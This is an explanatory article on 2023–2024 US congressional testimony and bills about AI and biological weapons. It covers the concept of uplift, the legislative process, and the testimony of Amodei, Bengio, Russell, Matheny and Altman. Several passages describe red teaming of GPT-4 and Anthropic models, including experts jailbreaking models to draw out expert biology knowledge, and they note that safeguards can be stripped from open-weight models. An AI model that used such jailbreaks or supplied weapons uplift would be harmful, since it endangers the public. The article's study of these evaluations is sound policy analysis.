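# Congressional testimony and US legislative proposals on AI and biosecurity, 2023–2024

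## Background: the threat Congress was told about and the path a bill must take

In 2023 and 2024, the United States Congress considered whether artificial intelligence (AI) could help people make biological weapons, and what the federal government should do about it. Leaders of AI companies and specialists in biosecurity, the field that works to prevent the accidental or deliberate spread of dangerous organisms, told lawmakers that the danger might be close. Members of both parties introduced bills in response, but most had not become law by the end of the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025).

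A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin that someone releases on purpose, and few people know how to make one that works. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) described a status quo in which most individuals cannot get hold of biological agents and only a small number of actors could cause large-scale harm. Congress had to judge whether AI would end the shortage of expertise that helps maintain this status quo. When Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced two bills on the subject in July 2023, Markey's office (2023) cited warnings that AI might let malicious actors "design dangerous weapons with limited technical knowledge". That phrase combines the fear that AI will help novices with the fear that it will produce better designs, which biosecurity researchers usually treat separately.

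### Uplift, and two ways AI could add to the danger

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system, compared with the best other resources available, such as internet search. A chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would have found just as quickly provides no uplift. If 5 in 100 people could complete a step with a search engine, and 8 in 100 could with a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift on that step would be 3 percentage points, however many correct answers the chatbot gave. In 2023 Sandbrink called it an open question whether the chatbots then available taught dangerous subjects any better than a search engine did, and he asked for controlled studies. Most of those studies came after the main testimony.

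One way AI could add to the risk is through large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Sandbrink expected them mainly to let more people do what experts already can. An LLM can combine many scattered sources, explain the result to a beginner and raise problems that the user did not know to ask about. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. One hypothesis is that it failed because its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. An LLM might have caught the mistake, though Sandbrink adds that the cult failed for other reasons too. He thought that LLMs might eventually direct laboratory robots, which could let a small group attempt work that once took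 a large team that was harder to keep secret.

The other route is through biological design tools, AI systems trained on biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, that scientists use to predict or design biological molecules. According to Sandbrink, these tools mostly extend what a skilled group could do. Some biologists hypothesize that natural pathogens face an evolutionary trade-off between spreading easily and killing often, and a designed pathogen might avoid it. States might also find biological weapons more attractive if design made them more predictable. The United States never included the agents it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. A more immediate problem concerns gene synthesis screening, which checks orders for custom DNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of dangerous use. Screeners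 compare each order with the sequences of known threats, and a designed sequence may resemble none of them.

Sandbrink called most of this speculative. An LLM could also let people use a design tool in plain language, or help them turn a design into a physical agent, which would enable more people to cause the greater harm that design tools could make possible.

The distinction matters to legislators because it affects which tools a rule would cover. In 2023 a few companies built the leading LLMs, at great expense. Design tools came from universities as well as companies, and their makers often made them freely available to download. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, counts 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, including some that are not design tools in the strict sense. Almost as many were released in 2023–2024 as in the four years before.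 A federal rule for the largest AI developers would therefore cover most of the leading LLMs but miss a great many biological tools. A rule for sellers of synthetic DNA would affect both routes, since it would apply when a design is made into physical DNA.

### Why knowledge is only one of the barriers

Much of the relevant science is already published, so if reading it were enough to make a weapon, capable people would no longer be scarce. A weapon maker also needs laboratory skills, materials and equipment. Someone who lacks any one of these will fail, so help with the reading does little for a person who cannot do the laboratory work.

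Laboratory skill is hard to write down, and researchers call the unwritten part tacit knowledge. Sandbrink divides it into three kinds. The first is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette, which a chatbot does little to provide. The second consists of small adjustments to a procedure that nobody has documented but that an experienced colleague could explain. The third emerges only when people from several specialties pool what they know. He thought that AI assistants might supply a good deal of the second and third kinds. Aum Shinrikyo is again an example, since its scientist had the relevant written protocols for one step of the work on anthrax but still could not carry it out.

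Materials are a separate obstacle. Export controls and special licenses make some equipment and ingredients hard to buy, and anyone starting from a digital design needs synthetic DNA to build it.

The central question in 2023 was how far AI lowers the skill barrier, and experts had not settled it two years later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 specialists, who described the same two routes and found uplift hard to estimate because it depends so much on equipment, materials and tacit knowledge. One participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and had tested models from 2022. The Federation warned policymakers against confidence in either direction, because impressive model output may not translate into real capability and today's bottlenecks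 may not hold.

### How the subject reached the agenda by early 2023

Two events did much to bring the threat to policymakers' attention, the first of which concerned chemistry. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how others might misuse its technology. The company's software proposed new molecules and scored them, normally penalizing predicted toxicity. Its scientists changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity than known chemical warfare agents. The team published the result in 2022. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the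 company's chief executive, Ekins, lists White House science and security staff among those who took an interest that March.

The exercise proved something fairly narrow. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug design, says the hazard lies in how easily the team redirected the software. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so their toxicity remains a prediction. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, objected at the time, in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that past weapons programs had repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought regulation based on this evidence could be premature. Toxic chemicals also do not spread from person to person, so applying this result to pandemics is an argument by analogy.

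The later event came in March 2023, when the company OpenAI released GPT-4, an LLM. The accompanying *GPT-4 System Card* described the model's risks and the safeguards OpenAI had added. OpenAI had engaged more than 50 outside experts, many of them for red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it do harmful things. For the section on weapons, the testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the information would be most useful to individuals and groups without formal scientific training, which is the LLM route Sandbrink would describe a few months later.

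But in the same pages, OpenAI called access to GPT-4 alone "an insufficient condition for proliferation", since a weapon maker would still need materials and laboratory equipment. Many of the model's answers were too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and these faults were more likely when testers asked for multi-step instructions. The testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances.

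This is suggestive but thin evidence of uplift. OpenAI was right to compare the model with search engines, but it didn't report how many questions or testers the comparison involved, and saving research time doesn't show that someone would succeed in the lab. Much of the card also describes an early version of the model with few safeguards. Still, a leading developer had stated that its own product could speed up research into weapons of mass destruction, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported on the weapons section that month in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023).

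### The path of a bill

A warning to Congress does not change the law until a bill passes, and a bill can stall at many stages. This account of the legislative process follows the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. The bill receives a number ("S." in the Senate, "H.R." in the House) and goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, or in the House to several committees if it covers several subjects. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair decides which ones to consider. A committee may hold a hearing, at which invited witnesses testify and answer questions. Hearings need not concern a particular bill, and a bill can advance without one, so testimony does not advance a bill by itself.

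The most important step is the markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. If a majority agrees, the committee reports the bill, which means sending it to the full chamber. Members call a bill "ordered reported" once the committee has voted and "reported" only once the committee has filed it, which can take a while longer. The bill then goes on a calendar, a list of measures eligible for debate, and many bills never leave it.

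The House and Senate handle bills on the floor very differently. House leaders can bring up a bill under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote, or they can set terms specific to the bill and pass it by simple majority. The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but any one senator can refuse. Otherwise, supporters usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the process can take days of floor time, so a modest bill can fail for lack of time even if no one is determined to stop it.

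Both chambers must then agree to identical text. Often one accepts the other's version. If not, they trade amendments or appoint a conference committee, a temporary panel from both chambers that negotiates a compromise. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. The 118th ended on 3 January 2025, according to UCF's library guide *Bills and Resolutions in Congress*. Any bill not enacted by then died, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it and start over. Most bills die this way. With two weeks to go, the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* reported nearly 19,000 bills introduced and 137 laws enacted. A late rush raised the number of laws to 274, according to GovTrack data cited in the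 Daily Caller News Foundation's *Congress Passing Legislation At Historically Low Clip*, which means about one bill in seventy became law.

### Vehicles, and the difference between a program and its money

Sponsors of small bills therefore look for a legislative vehicle, a larger bill that they expect to pass and that can include their text. The usual vehicles are the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year, the big spending packages, and laws that need periodic renewal. One such law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), is behind many federal health-emergency programs and became the main vehicle for the AI and biosecurity proposals. This practice has grown as Congress has passed fewer and longer bills. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) gives an average of about 828 bills per Congress in the 1950s and 355 across the five full Congresses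 before the 118th.

Attaching a proposal to a larger bill does not guarantee its passage. Negotiators from both chambers can drop text that one chamber added when they meet behind closed doors, as Roll Call's *NDAA a magnet for far-reaching amendments* (2022) cautioned about that year's defense bill. The larger bill may also stall, holding up the proposals attached to it regardless of their merits.

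Even after a bill is enacted, the work it calls for may not begin. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, explains that Congress normally acts in two steps. An authorization sets up or continues a program and defines what an agency may do, but only an appropriation provides the money. If a law requires the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health department's emergency office, to assess the risks of AI, ASPR must cover the cost from whatever Congress appropriates. Congress can also go on funding a program after its authorization has expired, which makes renewing a law like PAHPA somewhat less urgent.

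### Timeline, 2023–2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January 2023 | The 118th Congress convenes. |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 with its system card. |
| June 2023 | Senators Markey and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, ask the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to assess the potential harms of generative AI. |
| 18 July 2023 | Markey and Budd introduce their two bills on AI and biological threats, as Senator Edward Markey's office announced that day. |
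| July 2023 | The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) approves a renewal of PAHPA that carries AI provisions. |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives senators his forecast on AI and biological weapons. |
| September–December 2023 | Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues hold nine AI Insight Forums, mostly closed to the press, with outside experts. |
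| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI. It requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders, a step that Sandbrink welcomed as a first move toward a general rule. |
| 29 April 2024 | The White House science office issues its framework for that screening, a date that the Federation of American Scientists gives. |
| May 2024 | Schumer's group publishes its roadmap for AI policy in the Senate. |
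| 3 January 2025 | The 118th Congress ends, and bills not enacted lapse. |

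## Dario Amodei's July 2023 testimony

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the knowledge that would-be makers of biological weapons lack. He said that Anthropic's own research supported this estimate.

The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified alongside Amodei. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind LLMs. Four days earlier, Anthropic and six other companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and Blumenthal wanted advice on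 what Congress should require.

### The argument and its wording

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, misinformation and loss of privacy were already present. Autonomous systems that people could no longer control were a more distant worry. In between, two to three years out, he placed systems so good at science and engineering that someone could use them to cause destruction on a large scale, above all through biology. He asked the senators to concentrate on this middle group. His case about biology has four steps:

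1. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks and that takes specialized expertise.
2. The AI systems of mid-2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".
3. A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two to three years later suggests a substantial risk that they will fill in all of them.
4. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

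Amodei's argument started from knowledge that a search engine cannot find, so the common objection that chatbots only repeat the internet does not answer it. But he did not explain how a model trained largely on public text would acquire such knowledge. It might combine fragments from many specialist papers, as Sandbrink thought an LLM could, or reason from general principles. If the knowledge is tacit, even a bigger model may not acquire it.

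The argument depends mostly on the third step. Someone who can complete nine stages out of ten still has no weapon, so a model that fills in some of the gaps may change little, while one that fills in all of them could change a great deal. Even then, the fourth step doesn't necessarily follow, because knowledge is only one of the barriers. In his written testimony, Amodei referred to actors with the "technical capability" for an attack, which allows for other barriers, but in his spoken testimony he described AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks".

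The second, more important difference between the two versions is that the written forecast holds only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, shows that he dropped this condition from his opening statement. He was condensing six pages into a few minutes, and he went straight on to describe the protections in Anthropic's own models, so he probably didn't mean to withdraw it. Still, senators who only listened heard a prediction about the technology, without the written text's assumption that nobody would act. The written version is also harder to check afterwards, because if no attack comes, people can still disagree about whether the guardrails prevented one or the danger never existed.

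Amodei's wording shifted again under questioning. The "substantial risk" of the prepared text became risks that were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Near the end, Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do right away, and Amodei told him to aim at "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". Without restraints on AI by then, he said, "we're going to have a really bad time", which made the warning conditional again. The years 2025 and 2026 match his two to three years, but 2024 was only five months away. He never attached a percentage to any of this. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) was blunter, reporting a warning that same day that AI was much closer than anticipated to helping produce weapons of mass destruction.

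### What the growth figures imply

Amodei based the extrapolation on the pace of progress, which he called the single most important thing to understand about AI. He proposed roughly measuring an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He gave a growth rate for each factor but not for their product.

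| Input | Amodei's figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2x to 5x a year | 2 to 5 |
| Speed of chips | 2x every 1 to 2 years | 1.4 to 2 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 2x a year | 2 |
| All three multiplied | | about 6 to 20 |

Doubling every two years means growing by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, each year. Annual growth is therefore 2 × 1.4 × 2, or a little under 6 times, in the slow case and 5 × 2 × 2, or 20 times, in the fast case. The total reaches between about 32 and 400 times the starting level after two years, and between about 180 and 8,000 times after three. The full range for "two to three years" is therefore about 32 to 8,000 times, a 250-fold spread.

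These numbers measure what goes into training. Predicting a date from them also requires knowing how much more of it is required before a model can fill in a particular missing step. If it takes 100 times the mid-2023 level, developers would get there in about a year and a half at the fast rate and a little under three years at the slow rate, a range that fits Amodei's forecast well. If it takes 10,000 times that level, they would get there in about three years at the fast rate and more than five at the slow one. Nobody had published such a figure for any step in making a biological weapon, and some steps may not have one, because the obstacle is missing data or the need for laboratory experiments.

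Amodei had grounds for expecting improvement to continue. He wrote that he had helped to document the trend at OpenAI in 2018 and had seen it hold many times since. But general ability can improve smoothly while particular skills arrive suddenly, late or never. He wrote that people in 2021 thought it absurd that an AI system might tell a good joke, and that by 2023 chatbots often did. This shows that observers can be too skeptical, but he picked the example with hindsight. A fair test would count the skills that people expected by 2023 and did not get.

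Bengio was at least as worried as Amodei but less sure of the timing. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he stressed the uncertainty about how fast capabilities would grow, and told the subcommittee that superhuman AI might take a few years or a couple of decades because nobody can predict research. The two estimates do not conflict, because Bengio was forecasting a much larger change than AI supplying the missing steps Amodei described. Scores from several generations of models on the same biology test, with a marked level at which answers become dangerous, could have narrowed Amodei's estimate.

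### The study behind the claim

Amodei wrote that over the previous six months, Anthropic and "world-class biosecurity experts" had studied whether LLMs could fill in the harder steps of producing a biological weapon. He described the findings to the subcommittee only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered a fuller private briefing to any senator who wanted one. Anthropic had already briefed a number of government officials and private research institutes, and he reported that all of them found the results disquieting. He also noted that Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, had raised similar concerns with the Senate that March.

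The next day Anthropic published a longer account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Its staff had spent more than 150 hours with the experts. Together they first defined which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to do harm, and how accurate and how frequent the answers would have to be. On this view, a single alarming answer matters little, because an attacker has to combine many correct pieces. The experts then questioned the model through a secure private interface that lacked the monitoring and enforcement tools of the public product. They also learned to "jailbreak" it, which means wording requests to get around a model's training to refuse. Anthropic built automated tests from what they found so that it could repeat the exercise on later models.

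Anthropic reported that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, could sometimes produce accurate and detailed knowledge at an expert level. They did so infrequently in most of the areas it studied, but more often in others. The company saw "indications" that larger models did better, and expected access to other software tools to help them further. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with internet access alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. Both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and the company thought serious risks might arrive in two to three years "rather than five or more".

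The published account is more modest than Amodei's testimony. He told the senators that current systems showed the first signs of danger, but not that Anthropic thought the present effect was probably small. Anthropic's list of future experiments included measuring how much more an LLM speeds up harmful work than a search engine does, a comparison OpenAI had at least roughly tried for GPT-4.

Anthropic deliberately withheld some details. A list of the steps that a model can already help with would be useful to an attacker, so there are good reasons to keep it private. But Anthropic also withheld details that seem less risky, such as how many experts took part, how many questions they asked, how often the model was right, and how scores changed from one model to the next. A hundred and fifty hours is about four working weeks for one person, which is a serious effort for a pilot project but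 a small basis for a national forecast. Members of Congress who accepted the offer of a briefing could form their own view, while everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's judgment and the reactions it reported.

Other developers were commissioning similar work. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told senators that his firm had worked with the makers of leading LLMs since February of that year on red teaming and controlled experiments. Anthropic later ran small controlled studies itself. In one, described in its *Strategic warning for AI risk*, novices gained some uplift from the model, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

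### What Amodei asked Congress to do

The first of his three recommendations was to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips, to the chips, to the trained models on company servers. He wanted strict cybersecurity rules for frontier developers, including Anthropic. Such security matters for biological risk because a thief with a copy of a model can remove the safeguards that the company put on its public chatbot. Securing the supply chain was also meant to protect the American lead, giving the country "enough breathing room" to impose tough rules on its own companies. When Hawley pressed him on the dependence on Taiwanese chip factories, Amodei pointed out that moving that production would take perhaps five to seven years, while he expected the biological danger in two to three.

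Amodei next proposed what he called a "testing and auditing regime". Developers would have to safety-test every new and more powerful model at regular points during training and again before release, giving priority to misuse of biology and other national security risks. The companies had promised some testing at the White House that month, but Amodei wanted Congress to make the tests mandatory and bar the release of any model that failed. In his spoken statement, he added that outside parties and government security experts should run some of the tests.

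Amodei wrote that there was "a real possibility" that rigorous standards would slow AI development substantially, because developers found it hard to control AI systems even when they made safety a priority. He wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome", though ideally companies would instead race to be the first to meet the standards. It is unusual for the head of an AI company to tell legislators that a slowdown may be necessary, and he left this out of his opening statement.

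Amodei's third recommendation was to fund work on measuring and testing AI systems. Aircraft inspectors know a good deal about why planes crash, but the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and developers often learned what a model would do only after releasing it to the public. Amodei told Blumenthal that without better tests, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". He suggested funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, and the National AI Research Resource, a proposed pool of computing power for researchers. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, a later statement of company policy, again stressed how hard it was to build reliable tests.

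Amodei wanted a law within two or three years that would block models that failed a test, but he also said that nobody knew how to write good tests. He proposed starting with the existing tests and improving them along the way. He did not mind whether Congress created a new agency or extended the powers of an old one, as long as it acted fast. Bengio and Russell both wanted a single new agency, partly because no statute could anticipate what the rules should be a few years later.

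### Testers and recalls

Amodei had told Blumenthal in conversation about a company that used what were basically graduate students for the biological testing that Anthropic had given to leading experts. Blumenthal asked whether a law should set minimum qualifications for testers. Amodei said that he was "spiritually" aligned with the idea and that the level of expertise had to be very high, but he declined to name or criticize the company. In biology, he said, it had been essential to have world experts focus on a few things. He was less keen on fixed requirements, because a test that looks sound one year may turn out to be useless the next. He said regulators would need a way to add new lessons as they came, as they did in the early years of flying.

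An expert can spot errors and dangerous details in a model's answers that a graduate student might miss. But the exchange did not address the fact that experts already know the material, so testing with them cannot measure how much a model helps a beginner. Measuring that takes controlled studies of the kind Sandbrink had asked for. A law that required only expert testers would have produced little evidence of this effect, though it would have shown what models know.

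Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, put more faith in measures taken after release. He argued that companies should have to withdraw a system from the market immediately if it behaved unacceptably, and perhaps pay a fine. His examples in the hearing ranged from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons. A company could bring the system back only after showing that the behavior would not recur, and a company that couldn't might go out of business. Russell saw that threat as the proposal's main advantage. By his estimate, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into start-ups that aimed at human-level AI, far more than any government agency could spend on safety. He thought the prospect of a recall would push some of that money toward understanding how the systems work.

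Amodei agreed that recalls were necessary. He preferred to prevent harm through testing, but because the science was so young, he expected that companies would at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, judge a model safe and later find that it was not. For biological weapons, however, a recall is a weak second line of defense, because it can stop future users from getting help but can't take back what earlier users have written down. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, worried that recalls would need an enforcer because, in his experience, many consumers ignored them.

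### Open models

A company also lacks the control needed to recall an open-weight model, because it has published the trained parameters and anyone can run and alter the model. The witnesses called such models "open source". Blumenthal brought up LLaMA, a Meta model that he and Hawley had written to the company about.

Amodei stopped short of calling for a ban. He considered open release good in most of science, saw room for small and medium-sized open models in AI, and judged that the risks from those released so far were "relatively limited". He worried that if open models kept growing, they would reach the abilities he feared, and by then nobody could intervene. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, cut off a user or retrain the model, but it loses these options once it publishes the parameters. He thought there might be ways to release a model so that its guardrails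 are harder to remove, and wanted advocates of open release to solve that problem. In its published account, Anthropic added that bad actors might not need a very large model, since they could adapt a smaller one to biology if a good enough starting point was openly available.

Bengio went further, telling the subcommittee that the government could act immediately to stop further releases of large models. He said he had advocated open source throughout his career, but a few companies were now publishing models that cost perhaps $100 million to train and that others could adapt to a new purpose very cheaply. His written plan would let only licensed people and organizations access the most advanced models and their source code, and he wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI like those they have for medicine. He also recommended restricting how biotechnology companies share sensitive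 data, one of the few suggestions at the hearing that would have affected biological design tools.

Russell compared a company that publishes a dangerous model to one that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to put too much of it in one place. The label would not free the seller from liability, and he thought open-source developers should start asking whether they would be liable too. But he doubted that any authority could police the spread of software. In the long run, he preferred to build the check into hardware, since only a handful of factories can make advanced chips. Computers would run a program only if it came with proof that it was safe. He admitted this would be a huge undertaking.

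No witness at the hearing argued for publishing the parameters of large models. Publication lets outside researchers examine a model without the developer's permission, and it lets small firms and universities build on work they could not afford to repeat. Blumenthal acknowledged that openness was valuable for research, but nobody on the panel tried to weigh that benefit against the risk.

### Anthropic's interest in the rules

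Anthropic stood to gain from some of what its chief executive proposed. Much of the cost of safety tests and strict cybersecurity is the same for a large company as for a small one. Anthropic already employed red teams, had briefed the government on its preferred security practices and was moving to adopt them. Such rules would be hardest on competitors that had done none of this, and limits on open models would restrict products that people could use instead of paying for Claude. Anthropic therefore had a reason to describe the danger as grave and to recommend measures it was already taking.

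Hawley asked how much of Anthropic Google owned, and Amodei guessed a share in the low double digits. Hawley then cited press reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10 percent, which Amodei said sounded "broadly correct". Amodei added that Google had no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about computing hardware, since the investment came with a commitment to spend on cloud services. Hawley also asked whether there were plans to build Claude into Google's search engine. Amodei said that this was not happening at present and that he couldn't speak to the future. Hawley complained that a handful of very large companies would control the technology and decide for themselves what counted as ethical, and that licensing could make this problem worse. He did not accuse Amodei of inventing the biological risk.

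Amodei had also explained in writing why anyone who believed in such dangers would build the technology. He wrote that the benefits would be profound if the risks could be managed, and that abandoning the work in the United States would hand it to adversaries. He also argued that the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them and to warn of dangers. His reasoning explains why Anthropic exists, but it does not show that the rules the company favored were fair to others.

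Other parts of the hearing offer better evidence on that point. Amodei proposed standards that might slow his own company as well as others, and he did not seek to restrict smaller open models. He asked for government and outside groups to lead testing, and for public funding for research independent of any corporation. Bengio and Russell, academics who were not selling chatbots, asked for stricter measures than he did. Russell also disputed that licensing has to shut out newcomers. He said that a restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States every year. The comparison is limited, because a permit to serve food costs much less than a team of biosecurity experts.

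Amodei could be right despite Anthropic's conflict of interest, but the conflict made evidence that others could inspect more important, and Anthropic had published very little on biology. Two people at the hearing suggested ways to limit the advantage that regulation could give incumbents. Blumenthal said that industries often capture the agencies that regulate them, and he proposed letting citizens sue AI companies directly. All three witnesses nodded at the proposal. Bengio wanted a substantial share of the licensed organizations to be bound to spread the benefits of AI, through public funding or a duty to serve the global public good.

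## What other witnesses told Congress

Amodei was one of several witnesses who spoke to Congress about AI and biological weapons in 2023. The others came from think tanks, universities and OpenAI. Most of them thought the risk was serious. Some feared that a hostile state would use AI to design a worse pathogen, and others that a terrorist group would get expert help it could not otherwise find. One doubted that chatbots added much to the existing danger.

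### Jason Matheny's three appearances

Jason Matheny, who runs the nonprofit research organization RAND Corporation, appeared before the House Intelligence Committee on 28 February 2023. He had earlier worked on technology and national security at the White House and directed the agency that funds advanced research for US intelligence. *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) describes two threats that he thought deserved more attention, AI and synthetic biology, which is the engineering of organisms and their parts. He discussed them separately, warning that new biological tools might let a state, a group or even one person construct viruses capable of killing many millions, and listing cyber weapons and disinformation as the dangers of AI.

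Eight days later, his written statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), connected the two by adding "the design of advanced biological weapons" to the list of AI dangers for which the country was unprepared. He did not explain the addition. Much of the rest repeated what he had told the House, that private companies drive the technology, that it moves faster than policy, and that it gives intelligence agencies few signs to distinguish harmless work from hostile work. GPT-4, which made the subject more prominent, was released six days after the statement.

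When Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the committee, asked about China, Matheny said he worried that AI would "supercharge" research in other fields, according to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). His example was AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. He expected great benefits for medicine, but he thought states with fewer taboos than democracies could use such tools to develop new pathogens. Peters then asked about toxins and chemical agents, and Matheny turned to the idea of ethnically targeted weapons, in which he said China had shown an interest. He feared AI could help attackers find a population's vulnerabilities by aiding genome-wide association studies, which search the DNA of many people for variants linked to a trait.

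Matheny cited no study or intelligence report for these claims. He also told Peters that research had shown that the most virulent or transmissible pathogens were artificial. A few months later, Sandbrink presented a related hypothesis, that design might escape the trade-offs that limit natural pathogens. AlphaFold shows that AI can solve a hard problem in biology, but predicting a protein's shape is a very different problem from making a virus spread more easily, which depends on how large numbers of molecules interact inside a living host.

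Matheny applied the argument about novices to hacking that day. He told Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, that LLMs were already writing software and that, if the trend continued, many more people might be able to carry out attacks that only governments could mount at the time. His biological examples concerned governments with their own scientists. When Amodei told senators in July that Matheny had raised similar concerns, he was citing a warning about the same kind of weapon, but mostly about different tools and users.

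The last of Matheny's eight recommendations was more investment in biosecurity and biodefense, because AI might be used to design "pathogens that are much more destructive than those found in nature". Better defenses would also help against outbreaks that don't involve AI. In two other recommendations, which would have affected AI developers more directly, he asked Congress to consider a regulatory framework for AI and rules for tracking where the most powerful computing hardware goes and how people use it. He also told Richard Blumenthal that the potential for misuse was a reason to be "especially cautious about open sourcing large language models".

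Most of the committee's Republicans were absent for this testimony. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, the senior Republican that day, announced that his party would stay away because Peters had not let the psychologist Jordan Peterson testify by video. The other two witnesses, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, spoke mainly about bias, privacy and systems that do not work as advertised, and Venkatasubramanian complained that vendors overpromise.

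On 19 April, Matheny testified again, before the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) quotes him as saying that applying large models to "very capable biological weapons" posed grave risks, and that others could steal technology Americans had developed for benign purposes. In *Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's overview of that testimony, Matheny (2023) said that weapons without reliable defenses kept him up at night. He thought the most likely source of such weapons was a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology and chips. This brought him closer to Amodei, who also wanted to secure the supply chain.

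### Sam Altman's threshold

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified on 16 May 2023 to the Judiciary subcommittee that heard Amodei ten weeks later. His opening statement does not mention biology in the transcript published by Hendrix (2023). He suggested that the government might require licenses and tests for AI models above "a threshold of capabilities", but did not name the capabilities.

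Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman to define the threshold for regulating a model. According to The Washington Times (2023), Altman accepted that regulators could base it on the computing power a developer uses, but he preferred to base it on what a model can do. "In the spirit of just opining", he said the ability to manipulate people's behavior or beliefs would be a good threshold, and "a model that could help create novel biological agents would be a great threshold". When Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability or only the harmful act, Altman chose both and called himself "a believer in defense in depth", according to the U.S. Senate transcript.

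Altman proposed a threshold at which regulation might begin, but he made no forecast and offered no evidence that any model was near it. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* includes his explanation that he intended licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. He also told John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that he wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release and independent auditors to examine them.

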